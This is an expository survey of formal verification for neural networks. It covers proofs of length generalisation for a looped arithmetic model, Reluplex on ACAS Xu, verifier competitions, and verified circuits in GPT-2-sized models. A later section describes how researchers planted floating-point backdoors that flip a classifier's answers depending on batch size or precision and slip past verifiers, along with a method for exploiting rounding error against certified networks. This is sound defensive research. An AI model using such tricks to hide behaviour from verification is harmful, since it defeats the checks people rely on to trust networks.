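| 100 | 1 | 0.185 |
| 500 | 1 | 0.667 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.9998 |
| 1,001 | 1 | 1.0002 |

The network is right for 1,000 steps and wrong from step 1,001 on. Testing every run of up to 1,000 steps would find no errors, and for any longer limit, a network with a larger c would pass. If the same network sees only the current state and event after a fixed prompt, the amount added to the wrong answer stays at 0.006R, and the network is right at every length.

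This limits testing, but it doesn't rule out a proof from the weights. Anyone who reads c off the weights can calculate that this network will fail at step 1,001. The weights can also be used to prove that a network is right. Mohsenvand proves that a network that reads its earlier steps is also exact at every length if those steps never move any logit by more than τ and every margin in the table is above 2τ. Applying this to a real language model would require bounding the influence of an arbitrarily long text on each logit, much as compact proofs bound the effect of the parts of a network they don't explain.

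The theorem also relies on c having no upper limit. If the network's design is fixed and its weights are 16-bit numbers, only finitely many networks are possible. A finite set of tests, with one failing input for each faulty network, would then catch them all, but it could be far too large for anyone to find or run.

*On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (Qiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves that a single fixed transformer with rounded arithmetic can't do arithmetic at every length, even if it writes out its working. The sum 1 + 1 + 1 + … has a different answer for every number of terms, but in a long enough input the codes for positions repeat and tiny attention weights round to zero. Unlimited precision would not fully solve the problem. Qiao and colleagues also prove that the effect of changing one token shrinks towards zero as the input grows, so the margin on arithmetic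 can't stay above any fixed value. A transformer with an external memory and simple tools doesn't have this limitation. Sketchpad's sheet is such a memory, and because each pass reads only three cells, the smallest margin is the same for a million digits as for ten.

Current language models do make such errors, though not many. Mohsenvand gave 220 problems to Sketchpad and ten other models, with sums of up to 1,000 digits and products of numbers of up to 20 digits. Sketchpad got all 220 right. GPT-6.1 Sol got 217, Claude Opus 5.5 got 216 and Gemini 4 Argon got 207, and all their errors were on sums of 300 or 1,000 digits. The wrong answers from GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 looked just like their right ones, although each had between 1 and 637 wrong digits. The guarantee that Sketchpad is correct comes from the 2,446 views, and its perfect score adds little to that, since a model that fails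 more than 1% of the time could still get 220 problems right.

### Whether the computation stops

If the model's run matches the reference run at every step, the model halts exactly when the reference procedure does. If the reference procedure loops forever, so does the model, even though every step is correct. Checking the views therefore can't establish total correctness by itself, because that also requires a proof that the reference procedure halts.

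Termination is straightforward to prove for Sketchpad's procedures. For addition, the ranking function is the number of columns left to read. For division, each digit needs at most two corrections, and the number of digits to work out is fixed in advance. Greatest common divisors use Euclid's algorithm, where the remainders keep getting smaller. These arguments are standard, but Mohsenvand didn't formalise them in Lean, and instead assumed there that the reference procedures are correct.

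There may be no general way to determine whether a looped model halts. In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025) apply a classical theorem to show that no program can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs always meet a given non-trivial requirement. They recommend designing models that are guaranteed to reach a final state in finitely many steps.

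A language model can pass a complete check of its steps and still lack this guarantee. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) studied a Lag system, a simple machine that repeatedly reads the first two symbols of a string, adds one or two symbols to the end according to a rule, and deletes the first symbol. Their system has 1,857 rules and can run any computer program if given a suitable starting string. They found a prompt with which Meta's Llama 4 follows all of these rules correctly when it always picks the most likely token.

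The same induction applies here. If the model's input at each step is only the prompt and two symbols, and the model follows all 1,857 rules, then it simulates the Lag system exactly for as long as it runs. Checking the rules therefore proves that any answer the model reaches is correct, but not that it will reach one. Some computer programs never stop, and Turing proved that no general method can determine which ones. For a particular starting string, it may still be possible to prove that the run halts.

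Lewandowski and colleagues also got networks with random, untrained weights to follow all 1,857 rules. They trained one network to translate the symbols into inputs for the untrained network and another to translate its outputs back. Sutter and colleagues' perfect scores on untrained language models also depended on the translation. So a proof that every step is right can be valid and still show very little about what the network itself has learned.

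### What the proof leaves out

The guarantee for Sketchpad covers the model's steps, and several other parts have to work too.

The runtime lays out the numbers, moves the view and, for division and square roots, controls the outer loop. It never writes a digit of a result, but if it showed the model the wrong cells, the result could be wrong even though the model added correctly. The proof also requires the tables to contain every view that can occur, just as the proofs of Cai and colleagues require V to be complete. Mohsenvand argues this from the layout of the sheet and checked it on 1,000 random problems for each procedure, but didn't formalise it in Lean. The runtime also checks every view as it runs, so it would detect an unlisted one.

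A person or a program also has to turn the original question into numbers on the sheet. A conversational version of the model writes its own calculations for the sheet, and in tests it wrote the right calculation for 92.8% of word problems. When it writes the wrong one, the sheet still returns an exact answer to that calculation. Mohsenvand's fourth theorem makes this precise for chains of calculations, such as those needed to factor a polynomial. If every procedure returns the correct result for the numbers it receives, a wrong final answer means that a procedure was the wrong one for the job, some numbers were copied wrongly, or the results were combined wrongly.

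Mohsenvand took these procedures from pencil-and-paper arithmetic and taught them to the model by training it on the tables, so the model didn't discover any of them. The original Qwen model passes only 12 of the 2,446 views, all of them additions that just copy a digit. With eight solved examples from the same table in its prompt, it passes 158 of the remaining 2,380. Training covered every view, so the final check repeats the training set, but a perfect score is still a proof because there are no other views to test. For Nanda and colleagues' modular addition network, a perfect score on the training pairs was little evidence about the pairs left out of training.

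Teaching the steps also makes it easy to establish mechanism agreement at the level of the sheet, because every digit and carry is written there. What happens within a step is less clear. By swapping in average activity from other views, Mohsenvand found that the digit is fixed at about layer 20 of 24. After that layer, the swap changed the answer to the intended one in 159 of 160 cases. This shows where the model computes that 5 + 6 is 11, but not how. The guarantee doesn't depend on an explanation, because 2,446 views are few enough to run them all.

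### Layers that learned from answers alone

Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, proves results that hold at every size for networks that learned without being shown the steps. The task is to read statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker" and answer whether one person is another's ancestor. A language model with fixed weights reads each sentence, and a small trained layer connects the sentences. The layer learned only from yes-or-no answers about sets of 1 to 16 statements.

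The layer keeps three bits for every ordered pair of mentions of people, all off at the start. In each round of a loop, it turns on a bit for the pair (a, b) if, for some k, both (a, k) and (k, b) pass a learned test. Bits never turn off, and having more bits on never makes a test fail. The number of bits still off is therefore a ranking function, and the layer must eventually reach a state that no longer changes.

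A test depends only on the pair's bits and a few facts about the pair, such as whether both mentions name the same person, so a trained layer is equivalent to a finite table that a script can read off the weights. Two checks on this table cover sets of statements of any size.

The first check is for false yeses. Suppose the question is whether X is an ancestor of Y, and the right answer is no. We can put X and X's descendants in one group and everyone else, including Y, in another. No statement has a parent in the first group and a child in the second, so every such set of statements, however large, maps onto one small template that contains each kind of statement that can occur. By induction on the rounds, a bit is on for a pair only if it also ends up on for the matching pair in the template. If the layer answers no on the template, it therefore answers no on every such set.

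The second check is that the layer reaches every correct "yes" answer in time. If X is an ancestor of Y, a chain of parents and children connects them. The script looks for a set of bits that a single link gains after a fixed number of rounds, t₀, and that a longer stretch gains one round after both its halves have them. A stretch of L links then has these bits after t₀ + ⌈log₂ L⌉ rounds, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up, and the answer takes one more round. A chain of 1,000 statements therefore needs t₀ + 11 rounds.

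Mohsenvand trained 28 layers from different starting points or on different readings of the sentences. Twenty-three learned the task, and the checks prove all of them correct at every size. The halving argument covers 21, and a more general version covers the other two. Lean also verified both checks for nine of the 23, although the script that extracts the table from the weights runs outside Lean.

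The checks rejected the five layers that hadn't learned the task, including one that would have been hard to catch by testing. That layer moves along a chain link by link and needs 2k rounds for a chain of k statements. The layers have to answer within a limit that grows with the logarithm of the input size. For a chain of 100 statements, the limit is 11 rounds, but this layer needs 200. In one test on 3,000 random sets of statements, it was right on all of them when it ran until nothing changed, and wrong on only 4 with the limit in place.

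The proofs assume that nobody is their own ancestor, that each statement and question names two different people, and that the language model has read the sentences correctly. The largest model misread 2 of 24,192 test sentences. Mohsenvand also built part of the solution into the design, since the layers can only add bits and can output "yes" only when a bit is on.

The training questions did not determine whether people count as their own ancestors, so the 20 layers that learned from family statements ended up with different rules. When a question names the same person twice, 6 layers always answer yes, 13 answer yes only if that person also appears in a statement, and one always answers no. All 20 are still provably right on every question the specification covers.

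## Aircraft collision avoidance: proving properties without knowing the algorithm

A solver can prove facts about a trained network even if nobody knows how the network works. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this for a set of networks that advise drones on how to avoid other aircraft. Each network has 300 hidden units, while earlier tools could handle networks with 10 to 20. Much of the later research on neural network verification builds on this case.

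ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, originally looked up its advice in a table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. To replace the table, engineers trained 45 small networks that together take up less than 3 MB. Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Its inputs are five real numbers: the distance and direction of the other aircraft (the intruder), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It scores five advisories: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed) and weak and strong turns to the left and right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

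Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties the networks should have. Each specifies a region of inputs and a condition the scores must meet there. For example, if the intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away, almost straight ahead and approaching fast, the advisory must not be "clear of conflict".

| Situation | Required advice | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder | Score of "clear" below a fixed limit | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unresolved | 110 |
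| The same | "Clear" never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 |
| Intruder ahead, approaching | Not "clear" | 42 | All proved | 8 |
| Intruder ahead, flying away more slowly | Not "clear" | 42 | All proved | 3 |
| Intruder near, coming from the left | Strong right | 1 | Proved | 5 |
| Intruder far enough away | "Clear" | 1 | Proved | 50 |
| Large vertical separation | No strong turn | 1 | Unresolved | – |
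| The same, after "weak left" | "Clear" or weak left | 1 | Violated | 11 |
| Intruder nearby, after "weak right" | Strong left | 1 | Proved | 28 |
| Intruder far away, after "strong left" | "Clear" | 1 | Proved | 6 |

Of the 171 checks, 130 ended in a proof, 36 found a violation and 5 ran out of time. The settled checks took about ten days of computing in total.

The two violated properties had different explanations. When the previous advice was "weak left", one network gave advice that was inconsistent with the original table. Simulations had already shown this discrepancy, and Katz and colleagues wrote that retraining would address it. The other property failed in 35 of 36 networks, which sometimes rated "clear of conflict" as the worst option for a distant intruder. This behaviour turned out to be acceptable, and the property was too strict, because the networks are strongly biased towards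 repeating their previous advice.

### Two cases for every hidden unit

The solver searches for a counterexample, as in the earlier example of an AND network with noisy inputs. ReLU makes this search difficult because it leaves positive numbers unchanged but turns negative numbers into zero. Katz and colleagues explain their method with a network that has one input x and two hidden units, h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(−x). The output, y = h₁ + h₂, is the absolute value of x.

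Suppose the claim is that y never exceeds 1.5 when x is between −1 and 1. The solver receives the network's equations, the range of x and the negation of the claim, y > 1.5. Each of the two units is either active (it passes its input on) or inactive (it outputs zero), which gives four cases.

| First unit | Second unit | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Active | Inactive | x ≥ 0 and y = x, so y is at most 1 |
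| Inactive | Active | x ≤ 0 and y = −x, so y is at most 1 |
| Active | Active | x = 0, so y = 0 |
| Inactive | Inactive | x = 0, so y = 0 |

Within each case, every constraint is linear, so the simplex method, a standard procedure, can decide whether any values satisfy them all. None of the four cases allows y > 1.5, so the claim holds for every value of x in the range. If the claim had been that y never exceeds 0.8, the first case would have given a counterexample, such as x = 0.9.

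With 300 units there are 2³⁰⁰ cases, or about 10⁹⁰. Reluplex avoids most of them by delaying the split into cases. It treats a unit's input and output as separate variables and temporarily allows the output to differ from what the unit would compute from that input. For example, suppose it has to find an x between 0 and 1 for which y is at least 0.5.

1. It starts with every variable at 0 and raises y to 0.5.
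2. Since y = h₁ + h₂, it raises h₁ to 0.5.
3. The first unit's output now disagrees with its input, which is still 0, so it raises the input to 0.5. That makes x = 0.5.
4. The second unit's input is now −0.5 and its output is 0, which is already right.

The search ends with x = 0.5 and no split. Reluplex splits a unit into its two cases only after five such repairs to that unit. It also tracks the range each variable can take, and once it had split about a tenth of the units, these ranges often determined which case applied to each of the others. For the first property in the table, it needed about 37,000 splits per network.

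Reluplex answered eight simple questions about two of the networks, each in 93 seconds or less. Among general-purpose solvers, Z3 and CVC4 answered none of them within four hours, and the best of the others answered three.

### Bounds instead of cases

Most current verifiers rely on bound propagation, which computes each layer's range of possible values from the range of the layer before. The simplest version uses intervals. In the two-unit network, x lies between −1 and 1, so each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1 and y lies between 0 and 2. This bound is valid but too loose to prove that y stays below 1.5, because it doesn't account for the two units being unable to both be large at once. The same kind of loss weakened the compact proofs about the largest of four numbers.

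Linear bounds preserve this connection. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is at most (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) is at most (1 − x)/2. When we add these bounds, x cancels and the sum is 1. So y is at most 1, and the claim follows without any splitting.

Linear bounds also become loose in deeper networks, so a verifier can divide the problem. If we split the range of x at 0, even plain intervals are enough. From 0 to 1, the second unit is always zero and y is at most 1. The same holds for the other half with the units swapped. This method, called branch and bound, keeps dividing any part where it can't yet prove the property.

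A verifier that uses only bound propagation is incomplete. It can prove a property, but if the bounds are too loose it returns "unknown", even when the property is true. Reluplex and branch-and-bound methods can be complete, meaning that with enough time they either prove the property or find a violation. An incomplete verifier can still be sound, meaning that any property it proves is true.

Katz and colleagues proved that the problem a complete verifier has to solve is NP-complete. For NP-complete problems, a proposed solution is easy to check, but nobody knows a method that finds one quickly in every case. Checking is easy here because we only have to run the network on the proposed counterexample. To show that finding one is hard, Katz and colleagues turned a standard logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle is to make a list of statements true together, where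 each has a form like "p or q or not r". If true is 1 and false is 0, a single ReLU computes whether this statement holds:

1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + (1 − r))).

The result is 1 if at least one of the three parts is true, and 0 if none is. The network adds up the results for all n statements, so its output reaches n only if all of them are true. A verifier that can always tell whether the output can reach n can therefore solve every such puzzle. The inputs can be any real numbers, not just 0 and 1, so the full proof adds units that force them close to those two values. The theorem is about the worst case, and many networks people want to verify are much easier.

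### Ten days of computing, nine years later

An annual competition now compares neural network verifiers. In 2025 it had 8 teams and 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026 it had 13 tools and 30 sets of problems (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

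The ACAS Xu networks are still among the problems, and the first four properties are now checked on all 45 networks. There are 186 checks in total, each with a limit of 116 seconds. Three tools settled all of them, including the five that Reluplex had not settled. The properties hold in 139 cases and fail in 47. In 2017, proving the first property took an average of 2.7 hours per network. Most of the tools now use graphics processors, so better algorithms aren't the only reason for the speed-up.

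The winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds with branch and bound, and it settled 94% of the 3,373 problems in the main track. A deliberately simple entry that looks for counterexamples and then tries bound propagation once, without branching, settled 46%. Vibecheck came second, and the organisers marked none of its main-track answers as incorrect. Its developers built it in two months with Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code.

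The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard its properties are to prove. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties tested on an image classifier with 138 million parameters, though some of those properties allow only a few pixels to change. But it settled only 123 of 200 problems on two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each.

Another tool, ACT, reported that all 200 of the transformer properties hold and won that set. Its answers may be right, but we can't tell from its score. When tools give different answers, the organisers accept a claimed violation only with a valid counterexample, and without one, "holds" gets full points. For this set, the designers had also removed images on which a standard search found a counterexample, so a false "holds" would be hard to expose. The organisers marked ten of ACT's answers on other problems as incorrect, and even α,β-CROWN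 had one. The organisers hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check.

### What no hypothesis buys, and what it costs

Katz and colleagues needed only the networks' weights and a property to prove. They didn't have to know how the networks weigh distance against speed, whereas a researcher who reverse-engineers a network has to guess its algorithm before proving anything about it. Their proof doesn't rely on a theory of how the network works, so a wrong theory can't invalidate it. The same solver works on any network built from the same kinds of layers, and a researcher could run it on a circuit extracted from a larger network.

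The proof also applies to real-valued inputs, which can't be enumerated. The solver covers every point in the region where an intruder is straight ahead and approaching, which makes up about one forty-millionth of the full range of inputs. A sample of 1.5 million uniformly random inputs would miss that region about 96% of the time.

But the same figure shows how little that property covers. It forbids one advisory in a tiny region and doesn't specify whether to turn left or right there. A network could satisfy all ten properties and still give terrible advice outside the regions they cover. The proofs also explain hardly anything. Gross and colleagues suggested that a shorter proof shows more understanding, and by that standard 37,000 case splits show very little.

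Addition is unusual because it has a full specification. The rule that the answer must be x + y is short, covers every input and doesn't depend on any network. No such rule exists for recognising a dog in a photograph. If someone could write down exactly which grids of pixels show a dog, they could use that rule and would have little need to train a network.

Researchers therefore verify weaker properties. The most common is local robustness, which requires the network's answer to stay the same when no pixel changes by more than a small amount. One image classifier in the competition's problems is right on 83.5% of test images. For 66.0% of test images, a verifier could prove that it stays right when each colour value changes by up to 2/255. A person labels the original photograph, and the specification applies that label to nearby images, assuming that such a small change can't turn a dog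 into a cat. This assumption is reasonable, but it doesn't determine the right label for a new photograph.

ACAS Xu is an intermediate case because the original table gives an answer for each of its entries but doesn't define what should happen between them. Katz and colleagues note that the networks can sometimes outperform the table because their outputs vary continuously, so requiring perfect agreement with the table would rule out some improvements. Other tasks are more like addition, such as predicting where a record is stored in a database. Every record has a known right answer, and the competition includes properties that limit the network's error.

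### Verified in exact arithmetic, run in rounded arithmetic

Reluplex used rounded arithmetic because exact fractions would have been at least ten times slower. It measured the accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error was above one in a million. Katz and colleagues say this doesn't guarantee soundness. Even if the verifier makes no mistakes, rounding in the network's own calculations can break the guarantee.

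Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that this can happen with ordinary trained image classifiers. They used the complete verifier MIPVerify and five ways of running the same network in the PyTorch software library.

1. They took an image on which the verifier had certified the network as robust, and darkened it until the certificate was about to fail. The final brightness was within one ten-millionth of that point.
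2. They had the verifier find the allowed variation of this image that came closest to changing the network's answer.
3. They made tiny random changes to that variation, of at most 0.0000002 per pixel, until rounding errors pushed the answer over the edge.

Researchers found an image for each of the five ways of running the network that it misclassified even though the verifier had ruled this out. These images lie extremely close to the boundary of what the verifier can certify. An ordinary photograph is therefore unlikely to be one of them, but an attacker can search for them. A wide margin would protect against errors of this size.

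In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that fail much more severely. Their method exploits the way rounding makes a sum depend on the order of its terms. In the common 64-bit format, 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³, so 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, while 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Software usually picks the order for speed, and it can depend on the processor, the library and how many inputs the network handles at once.

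Szász and colleagues added a hidden unit to a classifier of handwritten digits. The unit detects such differences and then makes the network give wrong answers. One version was right on 98.11% of test images when a graphics processor ran them in batches of ten with PyTorch, but on only 0.11% when the same processor ran them one at a time. Another version was right 98.11% of the time in 64-bit arithmetic and 0.11% in 32-bit arithmetic.

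They then tried ten configurations of well-known verifiers on these networks. All ten detected the backdoor that depended on batch size, but none reliably caught the one that depended on precision. The verifiers also missed a harder backdoor, whose detector adds 512 ones, then 2⁵³, then −2⁵³. In that order every step is exact and the total is 512. A machine that starts with 2⁵³ loses each 1 to rounding and gets 0. Many verifiers widen their bounds at every addition to allow for rounding, but only for one particular order. Here that order involves no rounding, so the bounds contain only 512 and exclude the 0 that another machine could produce.

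This last result is partly theoretical, because none of the eight combinations of hardware and software that Szász and colleagues tested triggered the harder backdoor. All of these networks were built deliberately, and training is very unlikely to produce such a detector by accident. They matter most when someone verifies a network from a source they don't trust. A wide margin in exact arithmetic doesn't help in that case, because the network behaves correctly when computed exactly.

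Szász and colleagues suggest fixing the number format and the order of operations, and having the verifier follow both. Jia and Rinard also point to networks that use whole numbers instead of rounded fractions. Until 2026, the competition allowed counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could submit a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. The organisers now run every counterexample on a fixed version of the software. If the counterexample violates the property only within the tolerance, the tool still gets its points, but the result can't overturn another tool's proof.

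### Fetzer's argument about physical machines

Even a proof that accounts for every rounding error is about a mathematical description of a computer. The philosopher James Fetzer argued in 1988, in an article reprinted as Fetzer (2001), *Program Verification*, that no proof can guarantee what happens when a real machine runs a program. A proof can establish what follows from the program's text and the rules of an idealised machine. A physical computer's behaviour also depends on its circuits and power supply, and we can learn about those only by observation.

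Ten computer scientists replied to Fetzer in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (Ardis, Basili and colleagues, 1989), accusing him of misrepresenting the field's goals. They said the field had never aimed to provide an absolute guarantee. In answering the charge that verification is a failure this way, they conceded that the guarantee is conditional. Fetzer later wrote that he had always accepted program verification as a branch of applied mathematics, so the two sides seem to have disagreed less than their tone suggested.

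*Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a message to a system safety mailing list, offers a much shorter reply. Verifying a program means comparing it with a specification. If every possible behaviour satisfies the specification, the proof takes a single step, so verification can't be impossible. This refutes the most literal form of the claim, but a specification that rules nothing out is no use to a pilot. Fetzer's argument still applies to any specification that a broken chip could violate.

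The experiments with rounding suggest a more useful distinction, between what a theorem can cover and what must be tested. The number format and the order of additions are features of the real machine, but they follow rules that can go into the theorem. Testing is needed to check whether a particular chip obeys those rules and, for ACAS Xu, whether the sensors report the intruder's true position. Katz and colleagues also left open whether an aircraft that follows the networks' advice will avoid a collision, a question that mathematics could address.

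## A quote-closing circuit in a GPT-2-sized model

Katz and colleagues could give a solver an entire collision avoidance network because the network had only 300 hidden units. The language model GPT-2 Small has about 124 million parameters, and nobody can fully specify what text should come next. A more realistic goal is to verify only the circuit that performs one narrow task.

*Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (Tan, Maynard and colleagues, 2026) treats a circuit as a small part of a graph whose nodes are components, such as attention heads, and whose connections carry the output of one component to another. To run a circuit alone, a researcher cuts every other connection by replacing what it carries with a fixed value, such as zero.

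In *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, Somani (2026) verified circuits for closing quotation marks. The prompt contains a single or double opening mark, and the circuit has to choose the matching closing mark. Somani compared only the logits of the two possible closing marks, so an answer counts as correct even if some other token has a higher logit.

### Four properties of a circuit

| Property | What has to hold |
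|---|---|
| Agreement | On every prompt in the domain, the circuit chooses the same mark as a short reference program |
| Necessity | For each connection, there is at least one prompt on which cutting it changes the choice |
| Invariance | Two prompts that differ only in ways declared irrelevant to the task get the same choice |
| Robustness | The choice stays the same if each number in the circuit's last internal list shifts by up to ε |

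Invariance adds little here. If the reference program's output doesn't depend on the irrelevant differences between prompts, and the circuit gives the same output as the program on every prompt, then the circuit's output doesn't depend on them either.

Somani first checked these properties on a transformer with about 8,000 parameters and a 32-token vocabulary. The model learned to close quotation marks and to choose between a square and a curly closing bracket. Each task has 128 possible inputs. The quote circuit has three connections and the bracket circuit has six, and both passed all four checks with ε = 0.01.

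Running all 128 inputs settles agreement, so the solver's answer on agreement mainly confirms that Somani extracted and translated the circuit properly. Somani credits the solver with adding necessity and robustness. Enumeration could also settle necessity, since cutting each of the three quote connections in turn and running every input takes only 384 runs, but it can't settle robustness because there are infinitely many possible shifts.

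Suppose the last internal list feeds straight into the logits and has two numbers, and the right mark's output weights differ from the wrong mark's by 2 for the first number and −3 for the second. When each number shifts by up to ε, the right mark's lead falls by at most 2ε + 3ε = 5ε, so a lead of 0.2 survives any shift smaller than 0.04. For a list of any length that feeds straight into the logits, the choice is robust exactly when the lead is greater than ε times the sum of the absolute differences between the two marks' weights.

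The first small network had a normalisation step before the logits. This step rescales the list and follows different linear rules in different regions. If a shift could move the list from one region to another, the verifier returned "unknown". When Somani retrained the same design, the verifier returned "unknown" on 64 of the 128 inputs for each task, although no wrong choice turned up. A network without normalisation passed on every input.

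### Making a larger model verifiable

A solver can split a ReLU into two linear cases, as it did for the aircraft networks, but an ordinary transformer also contains operations that don't split this way. LayerNorm, the usual normalisation step, divides a list of numbers by its standard deviation, and attention multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. Somani therefore trained a model of GPT-2 Small's size with simpler functions for attention shares and hidden units, then removed the normalisation.

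Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, had shown how to do this for ordinary GPT-2 models. They replaced the changing standard deviation with a constant, one normalisation step at a time, and trained the model a little after each replacement. Removing every step at once damaged the models beyond repair. Somani removed all 25 steps this way, which raised the model's average loss on ordinary text from 3.1969 to 3.2056. A standard model trained on the same data had a loss of 3.1340, so most of the difference between it and the final model came from the simpler functions.

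Somani then looked for circuits that the model had already learned, in each round selecting a circuit on one set of prompts and testing it once on a fresh set. An earlier pilot, which had seemed to give perfect circuits, used 16 prompts repeated eight times rather than 128 different prompts.

| Round | Prompts used for selection | Quote circuit on fresh prompts | Bracket circuit on fresh prompts |
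|---|---|---|---|
| A | 256 | 256 of 256 | 247 of 256 |
| B | 512 | 256 of 256 | 255 of 256 |
| C | 768 | 511 of 512 | 512 of 512 |

The bracket circuit in round C was perfect only because it kept 340 connections and all 144 of the model's attention heads, so it hardly isolates anything. The quote circuit had 17 connections. Both tasks need the same basic procedure of finding the opening symbol and copying its type, so Somani attributes the difference to how this model happens to spread the two behaviours across its parts. The search doesn't rule out a smaller exact bracket circuit.

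After these failures, Somani built an exact circuit instead of looking for one. Somani gave two attention heads in the quote circuit, one in layer 7 and one in layer 9, short programs that select which earlier tokens to read. The programs use only the tokens' identities and positions. A program could, for example, select any earlier quotation mark. The heads still copy information with learned weights, but the program's selection is fixed for a given prompt, so the solver no longer has to handle products of two unknowns.

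### How a network routes around a program

Installing a program disturbs the rest of the network. In the small model, retraining the whole network restored the behaviour almost perfectly, but the programs could then be removed with no effect on the answers. Information about the opening quotation mark can reach the output by several paths, and the retraining rewarded right answers whether or not the network used the program to produce them.

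Somani next added a penalty whenever the network still worked without the programs. The individual heads became important, but part of the mechanism moved to a later head. A third method penalised bypasses in both the full network and the circuit, and also replaced that later head with a program. Only this method produced small circuits that relied on their programs and passed all four checks.

Even that method failed at GPT-2 scale. The retrained model got every prompt right, but it still did so when Somani removed both programs, so it had a backup path. To find out whether retraining had created that path, Somani switched off the two original heads in the model from before the programs were added. That model still chose the right mark on 1,256 of 1,280 prompts, so the backup path already existed and retraining had only extended it to the other 24.

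Other researchers had seen similar behaviour in ordinary language models. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) disabled single attention layers in a model with 7 billion parameters and found that a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer, partly making up for the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes the same partial compensation when individual heads are disabled in several models. A network may therefore normally use a part even if disabling it changes nothing.

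Somani solved this by freezing every weight outside the two program heads and adjusting only the weights inside them. Removing the heads therefore removes every adjusted weight, and what remains is the same as it was before the adjustment. No test is needed to show that the adjustment can't create a new bypass. The old backup path remains and still gets 1,256 prompts right without the heads.

With the programs installed and nothing retrained, the full model made 23 errors. Changing just two numbers, the overall strength of each head's output, corrected all of them. Somani kept a version with more adjusted weights because it predicted ordinary text slightly better.

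### A proof about a constructed circuit

The layer 9 head was unnecessary, so the final circuit has three connections. They run from the token embedding to the first layer's MLP, from there to the program head in layer 7, and from that head to the logits. The circuit passed all four checks on the 1,280 prompts, half with single quote marks and half with double. Cutting any one connection makes the circuit wrong on 640 prompts, all with the same kind of mark.

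The checks took 66.61 seconds in total. An earlier encoding, which gave the solver the whole circuit as constraints, needed about 494 seconds to build for a single prompt, or about a week for all of them. The faster method uses exact fractions to work out which linear rule each hidden unit follows on a given prompt. The circuit then reduces to two exact logits, which the verifier compares. The solver has nothing left to search for, so the method is essentially an exhaustive check in exact arithmetic, plus the formula for robustness.

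By that formula, every choice stays the same under shifts of up to 0.015 in the last internal list, which is above the required 0.01. These shifts are small, since the numbers in that list have a standard deviation of about 0.3 in the full model. The result doesn't cover changes to the wording of a prompt, because the shifts are inside the network.

The proof is about a circuit that Somani constructed. It doesn't show that the original model's attention follows the program or that the original model contains any three-connection circuit for this task. It also doesn't show that the altered model depends on the new circuit for most prompts, because the backup path can handle nearly all of them.

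The list of prompts is an equally important limit. Somani used the same 1,280 prompts to choose the programs, adjust the weights, select the connections and verify the result. Mohsenvand also trained and checked a model on the same 2,446 views, but those views combine to cover sums of every length, while the 1,280 prompts don't cover any other text. They are only a sample of the text in which someone might want quotation marks closed correctly, and Somani had fitted the circuit to that sample. The solver has already found an error on a short artificial input outside the list.

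The circuit does resemble one that a model learned in training, without an installed program. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained models on Python code while forcing nearly all their weights to be zero. In one of these models, an early unit detects an opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the output. Gao and colleagues tested this nine-connection circuit with ablations, which showed that it performs the task nearly perfectly by itself and that the model does badly without it.

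Understanding a mechanism can also reveal errors on untested inputs. Another of Gao and colleagues' circuits estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal from the opening brackets over all the tokens so far. They predicted that a long list would dilute the average, and the full model did fail on longer lists.

Somani also used a solver to test an explanation of Gao and colleagues' quote circuit. A candidate program had matched the circuit on every example in a finite dataset. The solver then found an input on which they differ: an exclamation mark, a double quotation mark and another exclamation mark. The program outputs a double quotation mark, while the circuit outputs a single one. The program's answer is presumably correct, but because it differs from the circuit's, the program fails output agreement and is a wrong description of the circuit.

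### Circuits that match over a whole region

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, find circuits that provably match the original network on every input in a region. They use small image-processing networks, and each region consists of all the images close to one of three given images. To compare a network with a circuit, they join the two into one network with a shared input. The verifier α,β-CROWN must then prove that the two outputs differ by no more than a set tolerance anywhere in the region.

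Their search starts with the whole network and tries removing one component at a time. It keeps a removal only if the verifier can prove that the smaller circuit still matches throughout the region, so the final circuit must match there too. For comparison, they also ran the search with a simple test on the three images instead of the proof.

| Network's task | Components | Kept after testing | Tested circuits that match throughout the region | Kept with proof | Time with proof |
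|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 31 units | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Guiding a taxiing aircraft | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

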